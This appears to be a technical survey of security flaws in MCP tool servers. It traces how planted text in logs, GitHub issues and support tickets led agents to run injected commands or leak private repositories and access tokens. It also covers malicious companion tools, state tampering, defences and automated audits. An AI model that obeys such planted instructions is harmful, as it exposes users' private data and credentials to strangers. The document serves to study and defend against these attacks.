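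The tester created the pod to print this message, so the test doesn't show how an outsider would get it into a log. That may be easy, since any visitor to an online shop that logs its searches can type a sentence into the search box. It is less certain that a model would obey one odd line among thousands of ordinary ones. The advisory doesn't name the model or give a success rate.

### Who could have stopped it

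The message crossed seven boundaries on its way from a visitor to the operator's machine, and different people control them:

| Boundary | Who controls it | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's text enters the log | The program's developer | Log an identifier instead of the visitor's words |
| Log enters the tool result | The server's developer | Return only the fields or lines that the user needs |
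| Result enters the model's context | The host's developer | Withhold tools that make changes while the model works with outside text |
| Model writes a second tool call | The model's developer | Train the model to ignore instructions in results |
| Client sends the call | The user | Read the arguments and refuse |
| Argument enters the command | The server's developer | Accept only valid namespace names, and start `kubectl` without a shell |
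| Command runs on the machine | The operator | Run the server under an account with few permissions |

The easiest reliable place to stop this attack was the point where the argument entered the command. Kubernetes allows only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens in a namespace name, so a pattern in the tool's input schema would have rejected the semicolon. There is no such simple rule for file paths and web addresses.

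Cleaning the log is much less practical, because an operator who wants to know why a search crashed the shop needs to see the search. The user had a better chance of catching the injected command, since the published steps seem to leave it to them to run the `kubectl_scale` call. Someone who knows Kubernetes would find `default; date` a strange namespace, but people who approve many calls in a row may stop reading the arguments.

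### What three patches changed

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53355* (2025) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and lists 2.5.0 as the fixed version. Corgea recommends `execFileSync`, the synchronous version of `execFile`.

Five months later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66404* (2025) described a similar problem in `exec_in_pod`, the tool that runs commands inside pods. The tool accepted a command as either a list or a single string, and passed strings to a shell unchecked. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting mcp-server-kubernetes package, versions &lt;2.9.8* (2025) notes that instructions in pod logs could trigger this flaw too. According to SentinelOne, the patched tool accepts only lists and deliberately doesn't support shell operators.

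That patch changes less than it seems to, because `exec_in_pod` exists to run commands. A requester who can no longer send `date; ls` can still send `date` and `ls` in separate calls. The patch does make the tool easier to restrict. A host can check the program's name against an allowlist when the name is a separate item, whereas a string that begins with `date` could go on to run anything. This may be why MITRE's *mcp-server-kubernetes potential security issue in exec_in_pod tool* (2025) has such a cautious title and a score of only 6.4.

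A third flaw, disclosed in June 2026, could be exploited without a shell. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) reports that the tool `kubectl_generic` passed any options it received to `kubectl`. One option sets which server `kubectl` contacts, and another turns off the check of that server's identity. An attacker could plant a line in a log that led the agent to use both options, and `kubectl` would then send the operator's access token to the attacker's machine. The token would give the attacker all the operator's permissions in the cluster.

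This is option injection, as in the reference Git server. In GitLab's description, the attacker is a developer who can deploy pods, and so can easily write a line to a log, but has no administrator credentials. The evidence is stronger than for the 2025 demonstration because a tester confirmed the full chain on a test cluster with a named model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Version 3.7.0 contains the fix.

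All three fixes apply after a tool call arrives. A log line can still lead a model to call `kubectl_scale` with a real deployment, a valid namespace and zero copies, which would take the program offline. Checking the form of the arguments can't catch this, because an operator may make the same call on purpose. An operator who uses the agent only for diagnosis can give the server a Kubernetes account that can read logs but not change anything, like the read-only database accounts described earlier.

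### Fetched data that a server treats as code

Hou and colleagues also describe search-solodit-mcp, a server that retrieves public vulnerability reports from the website Solodit. One tool takes a report's identifier, downloads the report and passes part of the response to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code.

Developers sometimes use `eval` as a quick way to turn text into a data structure, which is risky because `eval` runs the text as code. For example, `eval("2 + 3")` performs the calculation and returns 5, while `JSON.parse("2 + 3")` throws an error because the text isn't valid JSON, the usual format for such data. Using a parser for whatever format the site sends avoids this risk, since a parser reads data without running it.

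The Kubernetes attack chain fails if the model ignores the message. Here the server runs the response before the model sees any of it, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not prevent the attack. Asking the user to approve the call wouldn't help either, as with the French open-data server, because the only argument is an ordinary identifier.

An attacker would have to influence what the site sends, which may be much harder than getting a sentence into a log. Hou and colleagues present the case as an example of return-side risk because the fetched text also goes back to the model. But the more serious danger arises earlier, inside the server, and the server's developer can remove it without knowing anything about language models.

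### A tool that supplies another tool's arguments

In the Kubernetes attack, the log contained an instruction to the model. Outside text can also corrupt a later call without an instruction, if the model passes a false value from one tool as an argument to another.

In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this with a stronger attacker than the one in Hou and colleagues' threat model. The attacker publishes a malicious tool, and a developer adds it to an agent along with benign ones. The malicious tool is described as a helper for another tool's input or output. For example, a YouTube search tool takes a search term and a number separated by a comma. The agent first calls a malicious helper that is described as preparing this text, and the helper returns a different search term. The agent then passes that term to the search tool.

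Li and colleagues call this "preemptive polluting". A malicious tool can also run after the legitimate one and alter its results, for instance by raising every stock price by 10%. It can harvest data too, by declaring an argument for information the agent already has, such as the user's address.

To measure how often such attacks work, they built a program called Chord. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and were able to set up 66 for testing. For each tool, Chord used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a malicious companion tool, then gave a new agent five different tasks that required the legitimate tool. If the agent called the companion in fewer than three of the five tasks, Chord rewrote the companion's description and tried again.

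| Attack | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called the malicious companion | 50 (75%) |
| The companion harvested data | 48 (72%) |
| The companion changed the honest tool's input or output | 45 (68%) |
| The companion changed the honest tool's input | 35 (53%) |

The last row, which adds the paper's separate figures for the two frameworks, most closely matches a mixed chain. In one run, the agent was looking up Netflix's share price, and the companion replaced the stock symbol with Nike's.

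In these percentages, a tool counts as affected if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, so 68% is not the chance that a given attack succeeds. For half of the tools in the third row, the attack worked in at least two of the five rounds. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may choose their tools more carefully.

Better resistance to injected instructions would not solve the Netflix problem, because a stock symbol is ordinary data that the agent is supposed to use. The honest tool can't detect the change either, because Nike's symbol is as valid as Netflix's. A host could compare the symbol with the company in the user's request, but it would need a trusted source for the correct symbol, and that source would make the helper unnecessary.

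### State that the client now holds

The July 2026 revision of MCP created another way for returned data to affect a later request. It involves tools that need input from the user before they can finish. For example, a tool that deletes files may require confirmation.

Previously, the server could send the client a question while the original call stayed open, and it stored its progress in the meantime. The protocol also had sessions, which, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, tied a client to the copy of the server that held its session. This made it hard to spread traffic over several machines.

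Under the new rules, the server ends the call by returning its question and a string called `requestState`, which contains the state needed to resume the work. The client gets the answer from the user and repeats the original call with the answer and the string attached. Any copy of the server can then continue the work. Although the server wrote the string, it comes back as untrusted input because the client could have changed it.

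Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives an example of what can go wrong. Adapted slightly, the server sends out these notes:

```json
{ "step": 1, "op": "delete", "files": ["draft.txt"] }
```

A dishonest client returns these instead:

```json
{ "step": 2, "op": "delete", "files": ["taxes.txt"] }
```

If the server accepts the notes without checking them, it resumes after the confirmation step and deletes a file that nobody agreed to delete. Encoding the notes so they look like random characters doesn't prevent this, since anyone can decode and change them.

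Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat `requestState` as attacker-controlled. If the string affects permissions, access to resources or the program's decisions, the server must protect it against changes and reject it if verification fails. The usual method is a message authentication code, a short code that the server computes from the string and a secret key and sends with the string. When the string returns, the server computes the code again and compares the two. A client that changes `draft.txt` to `taxes.txt` in the string can't produce a matching code without the key.

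A signature proves that the server wrote the notes, but someone could still present genuine notes in the wrong place. The specification therefore recommends that the signed text also include:

- the identity of the logged-in user, so that nobody else can use it
- an expiry time
- the original method and a digest, or short fingerprint, of its main arguments, so that the notes work only for the same request.

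Even then, a client can send the same valid notes twice before they expire. For an action that must happen only once, such as redeeming a voucher, the server has to record that it has accepted them, which requires a little of the storage the new design was meant to avoid.

Before the revision was released, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri complained in *The New MCP Specification* that it left this protection to individual developers. That is now only partly true. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the standard server class in the official Python kit encrypts and verifies the string by default and rejects it after ten minutes. Developers who use the kit's lower-level class must add this protection themselves. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby kit leaves it off unless the developer supplies a key. The Ruby default seems a poor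 choice, because a developer who never reads that page gets a working tool with no protection.

This matters mainly for a remote server with many customers, where one customer might alter the notes to reach another's data. The single user of a local server could delete the file anyway, so it matters little there.

The model doesn't need to see `requestState`, and Körbächer advises clients to keep it out of the conversation. But the model does see the identifiers that servers can now return in place of sessions. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker can use injected text to read or plant such an identifier, and wants servers to validate it on every request. Validation would stop a thief from using Ana's identifier under another account, but a web page could still persuade Ana's own agent to use the wrong one of her identifiers,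 since each is valid for her account.

### Why a label is only a hint

A signature can't protect a value that the model is supposed to choose, such as a namespace. Hosts often try to protect these choices by marking returned text as untrusted. They may put a log between delimiters, or tell the model to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them.

An attacker can try to forge the marker that ends the untrusted text, so that whatever follows seems to come from the host. The host can prevent this by choosing a new random marker for each result. The markers then correctly show where the log begins and ends, but the model may still ignore them.

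Bound database parameters do enforce such a boundary, because SQLite parses the query before it inserts the value. A language model has no comparable stage, so any part of its context can influence its next tool call. Training can make a model much more likely to respect the marker, but an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version works.

Some evidence suggests that such hints fail. In an earlier version of *Les Dissonances*, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) tested existing defences against their malicious tools, including added prompts that tell the model to ignore injected instructions, and found them ineffective. This is only weak evidence about logs, because their attacker wrote tool descriptions, which an agent is supposed to follow, whereas an agent has no general reason to obey a log.

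A stricter label also has a drawback, because logs contain legitimate advice, such as error messages with instructions for the operator to restart a service or raise a memory limit. A model that ignored all such text would be poor at diagnosis, so it has to judge which advice to trust.

Marking is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and probably stops many crude attempts. To enforce the boundary, a program outside the model has to track the label and be able to refuse a tool call. For example, a host could require the user's approval for every `kubectl_scale` call after the agent has read a log. The rule would apply even if the model treated the whole message as true.

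## Private data that left GitHub and Supabase through returned text

The Kubernetes attacks exploited patchable flaws in the server's code. In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks that needed no such flaw. Each tool worked as described, but the agent combined the tools in a way that let private data reach a stranger.

### An issue that asked for a chapter about the author

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On a public repository, strangers can normally open an issue, which is a bug report or a request. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files, and lets it open pull requests, which propose changes to a repository. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository.

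*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, describes how its researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner turned these tools against an account's owner. Their test account had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes the issue they posted on the Pacman repository. In it, they praised the project and regretted that its author wasn't better known. As a remedy, they suggested reading the README file, or introductory page, of each of the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author.

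The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent did three things:

1. It fetched the issues. This result was untrusted, because a stranger had written one of them.
2. It read files in the private repositories. These results were private.
3. It opened a pull request on the Pacman repository. This call carried the data out, in its arguments.

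The pull request named the owner's private repositories and disclosed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code has no flaw and concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem with server patches alone. That conclusion is right for an agent that also uses other companies' tools. But GitHub later added server settings that would have stopped this particular attack, with some drawbacks for the user.

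The user could also have stopped the attack. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, and a user who read the last one would have seen that it would post their salary to a public page. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It gives no success rate for the attack, and newer models have since replaced Claude 4 Opus.

### A support ticket that asked for access tokens

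Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for developers of web and mobile apps. Many of these developers use row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that lets them set rules for which rows of a table each account may read. In a help desk's database, such a rule can limit customers to their own tickets.

The AI security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a help desk of this kind in 2025. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest support tickets. The agent uses the database role `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level rules (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). One of the tickets contains instructions for the agent to read the table `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket as a new message (Pomerium, *When AI Has Root*). The attacker, who opened the ticket as a customer, can then read the tokens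 there.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that the server in this case simply had a higher privilege. Both descriptions are accurate, because the rules were on but the agent's role was exempt from them, so they would not have protected anyone's tokens. Supabase also wrote in September 2025 that nobody had reported an actual leak of a customer's data through MCP.

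The two attacks follow the same steps:

| Step | GitHub | Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger plants text | An issue on a public repository | A support ticket |
| The user makes an ordinary request | Look at the open issues | List the latest tickets |
| Untrusted text reaches the model | The issue | The customer's message |
| The model requests private data | Files in private repositories | The table `integration_tokens` |
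| The model sends the data out | A pull request | A new message in the ticket |
| The stranger collects the data | On a page that everyone can read | In the stranger's own ticket |

In the GitHub and Supabase cases, the attacker only influences which calls the model makes, and the harmful argument is the owner's own data. A check on the argument's characters would not catch the leak, because a salary in a pull request is valid text. Such a check would have caught `default; date`, the harmful argument that the attacker supplied in the 2025 Kubernetes demonstration.

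The differences between the cases matter for defence. On GitHub, the stranger's text and the private data were in different repositories, so a rule about repositories could keep them apart. In the Supabase case, the help desk's tickets and tokens were in the same database. GitHub's server also has separate tools for reading files and opening pull requests, so a user can approve one without the other. Supabase's `execute_sql` tool can both read and write unless the user restricts it, so a user who always allows it in order to list tickets also allows the rest of the attack.

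### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", set out what such a theft requires. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can influence
- a way to send data out.

Willison finds all three in GitHub's server. A stricter test is to remove them one at a time. If the agent's credential had covered only the Pacman repository, the pull request could have contained only public information. If the agent had never seen the stranger's issue, it would have had no reason to open the private files. If it had been unable to post publicly, it might still have read those files, but the stranger would not have seen the result.

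The Supabase attack also needed all three conditions. It would fail if the agent couldn't read `integration_tokens`, if the query returned no text from customers, or if the agent couldn't write to the ticket.

Even together, they don't guarantee a theft, because the model may ignore the planted text or the user may refuse a tool call. But Willison is suspicious of products advertised as detecting 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

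The conditions apply to the whole agent, so no single server has to meet all of them. One server might read web pages, another might open private files, and a third might send messages. Each could look safe to its developer, who can't know what else the user has connected. An agent can also leak private data in less obvious ways, such as by loading an image or showing the user a link, as Willison points out.

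Supabase cites Willison but restates his conditions "in technical terms" as a model that understands instructions, autonomous tool calling and access to private data. This list leaves out untrusted content and a way to send data out. Nearly every agent meets the first two conditions on the list, so a developer who relied on it might think that removing the private data was the only remedy.

Many useful jobs need all three conditions. An agent that answers customers' emails, for example, has to read what strangers write, look up their accounts and send replies. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, which would rule out such an agent. A developer building one for a single company can instead restrict its replies, as in the earlier support-ticket example, and limit each lookup to the customer who wrote.

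People can also split some jobs between two conversations, one that sorts public issues without access to private repositories and one that works on private code without reading anything from strangers. This helps only if nobody copies the strangers' text from the first conversation into the second.

### Asana's leak without an attacker

Private data can reach the wrong person through a tool result even if nobody has planted an instruction. In 2025, a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a maker of project management software, may have let users see other customers' data.

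In a quarterly report to investors, Asana attributes this to "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature". The report dates the problem to June 2025 and refers to "certain customers" without saying how many. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, Asana released the server on 1 May, apparently with the bug already in it, and discovered the problem on 4 June. The exposure may have lasted nearly five weeks, most of them in May.

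According to the notice, Asana took the server offline as soon as it found the bug. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status updates, dates the start of the outage to 5 June. Asana described the outage as "maintenance" in those updates until 16 June, when it disclosed the bug and wrote to customers. The server came back online the next day.

TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the scale at roughly 1,000 customers, a figure Asana gave to the news site BleepingComputer. The figure probably counts customers who used the server, not confirmed leaks, because Asana notified every company that had a user on the server. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another customer's data.

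Of Willison's conditions, only access to private data mattered here. The tool result itself leaked the data, so the agent didn't need to read a stranger's text or send anything anywhere. Before returning a record, the server has to check that the person asking is allowed to see it, as services with many customers have long had to do.

A model between the server and the user might make such a leak harder to notice. Someone who opens another company's task list would probably see the mistake at once, but a model's summary could mix a few of that company's tasks with the user's own. Asana asked customers to review the data they had obtained from the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

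### Filtering what strangers write

GitHub and Supabase have both added protections, most of which the user has to switch on. They weaken different conditions:

| Protection | Condition it weakens | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's lockdown mode | Untrusted content | The agent can't read outsiders' bug reports and comments |
| GitHub's text sanitising | Untrusted content, but only hidden text | Very little |
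| Read-only mode, on either service | A way to send data out | The agent can't make changes |
| GitHub's push protection | A way to send data out, but only for secrets such as keys | An occasional false alarm |
| Supabase's project-scoped mode | Private data in other projects | The agent can't work across projects |
| A Supabase database with test data | Private data | The agent can't answer questions about real customers |

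GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode in December 2025. It hides text in public repositories unless the text's author has push access, meaning permission to change the repository directly. The tool that reads issues returns an error if an outsider wrote the issue, and it leaves out outsiders' comments on other issues. Lockdown mode does not affect private repositories.

Lockdown would have stopped the Pacman attack by hiding the planted issue. But people without push access write many of the bug reports on a popular public project, so a maintainer who wants an agent to sort them can't use lockdown. The filter also checks only who posted a text, so if a maintainer pastes a stranger's report into a new issue, the agent can read it.

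Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) reports a bug in the filter itself. When several people used one copy of the server over HTTP, lockdown mode checked authors' access with the first user's credentials. As at Asana, the server failed to keep its users apart. Later users got answers based on what the first user could see, so the filter could misjudge whether a text was safe. The flaw affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1.

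The same December release made the server sanitise issues and pull requests by default. It removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text inside code blocks. In GitHub's example, a code block contains a hidden request for a list of private repositories above the visible line `print("Hello, world!")`, and only the visible line reaches the model. This makes human review somewhat more reliable, because the user and the model now see nearly the same text. Sanitising would not have changed the Pacman issue, which was in plain English.

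Because query results can contain text written by strangers, Supabase wrapped them in warnings not to follow any commands they contained. It also experimented with a second model to detect dangerous content. According to the company, these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

### Closing the way out

GitHub recommends read-only mode for "safe exploration". In this mode the agent could not have opened the pull request, but it also could not have made any other change, even a harmless reply to an issue. Since December 2025, GitHub has offered more precise control by letting users enable individual tools by name. A user who only needs an agent to read files and pull requests can load those two tools and leave out the other 25 in their groups. GitHub promotes this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but it also prevents data from leaving through the tools that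 the host doesn't load.

Supabase's current instructions recommend read-only mode by default, but the user still has to add `read_only=true` to the server's URL. The server then runs queries as a PostgreSQL user that can't write, and it disables 11 other tools that make changes. Restricting the database user is the reliable kind of limit described earlier.

Read-only mode would have kept the tokens out of the attacker's ticket. But the agent might still have read them into the conversation, and another server's tool could then have sent them elsewhere. Supabase says prompt injection remains the main concern in read-only mode. Blocking outgoing network traffic can close some of the remaining routes.

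Push protection is narrower. GitHub (2025) added it to its MCP server in August 2025 to stop agents from leaking credentials. According to GitHub's documentation, it blocks keys, tokens and similar secrets in the server's responses and in actions such as creating an issue. It is on by default for public repositories, and a user can override a block. The tokens in the Supabase attack are the kind of data it blocks, but it doesn't cover Supabase. The salary and moving plans in the Pacman attack would probably have passed because they aren't credentials.

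Invariant Labs and Supabase also discuss user approval, which can block the outgoing call without disabling a tool. Supabase advises users to keep approval on, but warns that they will tire of it and that an attacker may push the revealing part of a call off the screen.

### Narrower credentials

An agent can't leak a file that its credential doesn't let it read. In the Pacman attack, an access token limited to the repository the user asked about would have been enough for the request. But people have to create and replace such tokens, and a token for one repository blocks the agent when the next task involves a second.

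Since January 2026, GitHub has matched the list of tools to the permissions of the user's token (GitHub, 2026). This keeps the model from attempting calls that GitHub would refuse anyway. It doesn't reduce the token's permissions, so a user who grants broad permissions still gets an agent with broad access.

Invariant Labs proposes a more flexible limit: an agent may use any repository, but only one per session. A program between the client and the server compares each call with the earlier ones and refuses it if the owner or repository has changed. Under this rule, the agent could not have opened a private repository's README after reading the Pacman issues. The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as checking how a program in one repository uses a library in another. Invariant Labs sells a product that enforces such rules, but the rule is simple and, unlike a detector, doesn't depend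 on classifying text as malicious.

The program that enforces the rule needs to identify which calls belong together. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so the server no longer gets this information through the protocol. The natural place to enforce the rule is therefore the host or a proxy beside it.

Supabase's project-scoped mode resembles the one-repository rule but would not have protected the help desk, whose tickets and tokens were in the same project. Supabase's feature groups, which turn whole sets of tools on or off, would not have helped much either, because the agent needed the database tools to list the tickets.

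Supabase's strongest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. It suggests using development copies or anonymised data instead. This keeps private data away from the agent, which can still help write and test an app. The advice doesn't suit the developer in the demonstration, who wanted to see the latest real tickets. Supabase also concedes that many people who build apps with AI have only one database and develop directly on it.

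In the same September 2025 post, the company announced plans for access tokens that limit both the tools and the data an agent can use. A token that allowed reading tickets but not `integration_tokens` would have suited the help desk better than having to choose between access to everything and a test copy.

### Returning fewer fields

A server can also reduce what it returns from the data an agent is allowed to use. Suppose a ticket looks like this:

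```json
{
  "id": 118,
  "status": "open",
  "opened": "2026-11-30",
  "message": "My parcel never arrived."
}
```

If the developer wants to know how many tickets are open, the agent needs only `status`. A tool that returns the first three fields answers the question without showing the model anything a customer wrote. Those fields hold a number, a date and a status from a fixed list, which leave no room for an instruction. A subject line could contain one, because customers write that too.

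The tool's developer has to choose these fields in the server, because telling the model to ignore `message` would still leave the text in its context. For an agent that writes its own SQL, the operator can create a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) with only the safe columns, and give the agent's database account access to the view but not to the full table.

Leaving out fields also works for private data. A tool that reports whether a customer's integration is working can return `connected: true` and keep the token on the server. However, someone has to predict which fields a task needs, and a later task may need a field that was left out.

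Some tasks require the agent to read risky text. It can't summarise complaints, for instance, without reading `message`. The operator then has to remove one of the other conditions, for example by using an account that can read tickets but not `integration_tokens`.

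## Three automated audits of open-source servers

People found most of the flaws described so far by examining individual servers closely. In 2026, three research teams wrote programs that search open-source MCP servers in bulk. Their results differ widely on how common such flaws are. One team confirmed flaws in fewer than 1% of the servers it examined, and another in 43%.

MCP-BiFlow (Hou and colleagues, May 2026) reads source code without running it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a program that reads the code for flaws and then tests whether an agent can be led to them. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program that derives checks from the tools' descriptions and runs the tools.

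### Finding the code behind a tool

Before a program can trace data through a server, it has to find where tool calls enter the code. Hou and colleagues examined 200 servers by hand and found no standard entry point. In 54 of 100 Python projects, a label directly above a function declared it as a tool. In 44 of 100 JavaScript and TypeScript projects, one general handler received every call and chose a function by the tool's name, as fetch-mcp does. Of all 200 projects, 44 fitted none of the main patterns.

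MCP-BiFlow recognises 10 ways of announcing a tool to clients and 16 ways of directing a call to the right function. For `fetch_html`, the announcement shows that the tool exists, and the general handler shows that calls to it go to `Fetcher.html`. MCP-BiFlow then analyses only the branch of the handler that belongs to that tool. Otherwise, the arguments of one tool would appear to reach the operations of every other tool that shares the handler.

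MCP-BiFlow then traces forward from the tool call's arguments and backward from the returned result, and reports a flow only if it connects a source to a sink with no strong guard between them. A language model decides only the unclear cases, such as whether the requester still controls a value after validation.

When the team switched off handler recovery, the number of confirmed instances in a reviewed set fell from 424 to 287. The same flaw can produce several instances. Switching off the language model's judgement of guards removed no confirmed instances but left reviewers with more doubtful ones.

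### Known flaws found and missed

To test the program, Hou and colleagues collected 32 publicly known flaws and ran four existing scanners on them for comparison:

| Program | How it works | Known flaws found, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | GitHub's analyser, which runs queries over code | 1 |
| Semgrep | Rules that match patterns in code | 8 |
| Snyk Code | A commercial analyser that recognises some MCP servers | 10 |
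| MCPScan | MCP-specific rules and a language model | 11 |
| MCP-BiFlow | Handler recovery and tracing in both directions | 30 |

CodeQL's score reflects its default queries, which don't treat a tool's arguments as untrusted. Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP on CodeQL with 1,232 lines of their own queries, so the engine can follow data from those arguments. MCPScan's score is also a little unfair, because at least six of the 32 flaws are of kinds it isn't designed to detect. The test measures missed flaws but not false alarms, because every case in it was vulnerable. A program that flagged all code as unsafe would have scored 32.

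The paper's text and results table disagree on which two flaws MCP-BiFlow missed. The text lists the flaws in fetch-mcp, the paper's running example, and in mastra, a framework for building agents. According to the text, MCP-BiFlow loses track of the fetch-mcp arguments when a function unpacks an object into separate variables. The table instead lists the fetch-mcp flaw as found and one in xcode-mcp-server as missed. Either version gives a total of 30. The text seems more likely to be right, because `_fetch` does unpack its argument this way. The program and data are public, so rerunning the test could settle the question.

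### From 15,452 repositories to 118 paths

For the survey, Hou and colleagues gathered 75,380 links from three public registries. After removing duplicates, clients, templates and similar entries, they kept 15,452 repositories in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They merged near-identical reports into 549 groups in 424 servers and reviewed these by hand in two passes. They rejected 216 groups in the first pass. In the stricter second pass, they confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers and rejected the rest.

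The rejections show how much a raw count can exaggerate. In 122 of the 216 groups, the requester didn't control where a network request went. In another 53, the target was fixed or came from the server's settings. For example, a tool that always contacts the same weather service can contain a path from an argument to `fetch` without letting the requester choose the destination.

The count of 87 servers is best read as a minimum, because the team reviewed only the highest-risk reports and confirmed only paths it considered solid enough to disclose to the developers. Hou and colleagues warn against treating the gap between 549 and 118 as a measure of the program's precision.

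Of the 118 paths, 111 lead to running a command or other code, 5 to a database query and 2 to a network request. Shell calls through `exec`, `execSync` and `execAsync` account for 97 of them. No confirmed path leads to a file operation.

### Leading an agent to the flaw

VIPER-MCP directly tests whether an agent would send a harmful value along a path in the code, because the path may be useless to an attacker if no agent would. Its first stage traces arguments to sinks for command injection, SSRF and path traversal. An ordinary CodeQL alert gives only a location in a file, so further queries identify the function around it and the tool that function serves.

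In the second stage, a language model writes a request in plain language that should make an agent call that tool. An agent connected to a copy of the server receives the request, and monitoring code inside the server records whether the chosen value reaches the sink. If it doesn't, the program revises the request based on how far the last attempt got and tries again. Sun and colleagues count a flaw as confirmed only if the operation runs and has an observable effect.

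The agents often corrected an odd-looking value or rewrote it as a harmless one before calling the tool. This gives a server some accidental protection, but further attempts could get past it. In a test with five smaller models, the choice of agent made little difference, but the choice of model to write the requests had a very large effect, partly because one of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused nearly every time. With the most successful request writer, the program triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of 130 servers, depending on which model played the agent.

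These requests went straight to the agent, as a user's message would. The test therefore shows that an agent can pass a harmful value to a sink, which a code scan alone can't show. It doesn't measure how often a model would follow the same request if it came from a stranger's web page or log entry.

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 GitHub repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. These flaws had received 67 CVE identifiers by the time of the paper. The paper's CVE list has 66 entries: 34 for command injection, 23 for path traversal, 8 for SSRF and one for both path traversal and SSRF.

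### How to read VIPER-MCP's error rates

The team measured errors on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of exploitable ones. It compared VIPER-MCP with MCPSafetyScanner, in which language-model agents probe a server, and with Cisco's MCP Scanner, which in this test judged mainly the tools' descriptions:

| Program | Sound servers wrongly flagged, of 130 | Vulnerable servers missed, of 130 |
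|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |

VIPER-MCP's low miss rate is partly due to the choice of servers. Of the 130 vulnerable servers, 67 were included because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. According to the paper, the ten misses involve types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't check for, such as SQL injection, so they are presumably all among the other 63 servers. The miss rate on independently discovered flaws would then be about 16%, still far lower than either competitor's overall rate.

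Zero false alarms in 130 servers is a good result, but a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2% could easily produce it by chance. In a scan of 39,884 servers, a rate of 1% would mean about 400 false alarms. The observed effects are therefore better evidence that the 106 flaws are real than the false-alarm rate is.

### Checks taken from the tool's own description

ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on many generated inputs and watches for faults. Ordinary fuzzers look mainly for crashes, but a tool can open the wrong file and return it without crashing, so Ananto and colleagues needed another way to recognise a fault.

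The team uses the tool's description, which its developer wrote to tell a model what the tool does. If the description limits access to "a file within the workspace", then opening `../payroll/today.txt` violates that limit, even though the schema accepts any string. The team wrote 74 checks for different kinds of fault. For each tool, a language model selects the relevant checks from the description, specifies how the tool should respond to forbidden input and writes some starting inputs. The fuzzer then varies those inputs for 60 seconds without the model, and the fixed checks determine what counts as a fault.

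How much ToFu can observe depends on the server's programming language. In Python servers, it records which files a tool opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. It can't record these in JavaScript servers, so it relies mostly on the tool's output and on whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused. These signals were enough to show that one screenshot tool, whose description mentioned only web pages, would also return pictures of files on the server's disk.

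Ananto and colleagues also found that six frameworks for building agents can treat text as a tool call and execute it when an attacker has only asked the model to repeat that text.

The team could run tools on only a minority of the servers. It began with 13,875 records and kept 2,222 repositories that had at least ten stars on GitHub and met its other criteria. Of these, 1,404 were in Python or JavaScript and contained a recognisable tool. The team could install and get a list of tools from only 482 of them. Of those, 417 carried out at least one tool call, and 273 returned at least one success. Many of the rest needed a password or an outside service that the team didn't have.

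On those 273 servers, ToFu produced 508 candidate bugs. The team reproduced them, read the code and considered what each server was for. It rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers:

| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
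| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

In reflected output, a tool returns part of its input without neutralising special characters. This can be serious if a browser displays the result, but it usually matters less when the reader is the model that wrote the input. In log injection, a value containing a line break can create what looks like a separate log entry, which could mislead an operator or an agent that later reads the log. These two types make up 173 of the 253 bugs, so the total overstates how many servers an attacker could seriously harm.

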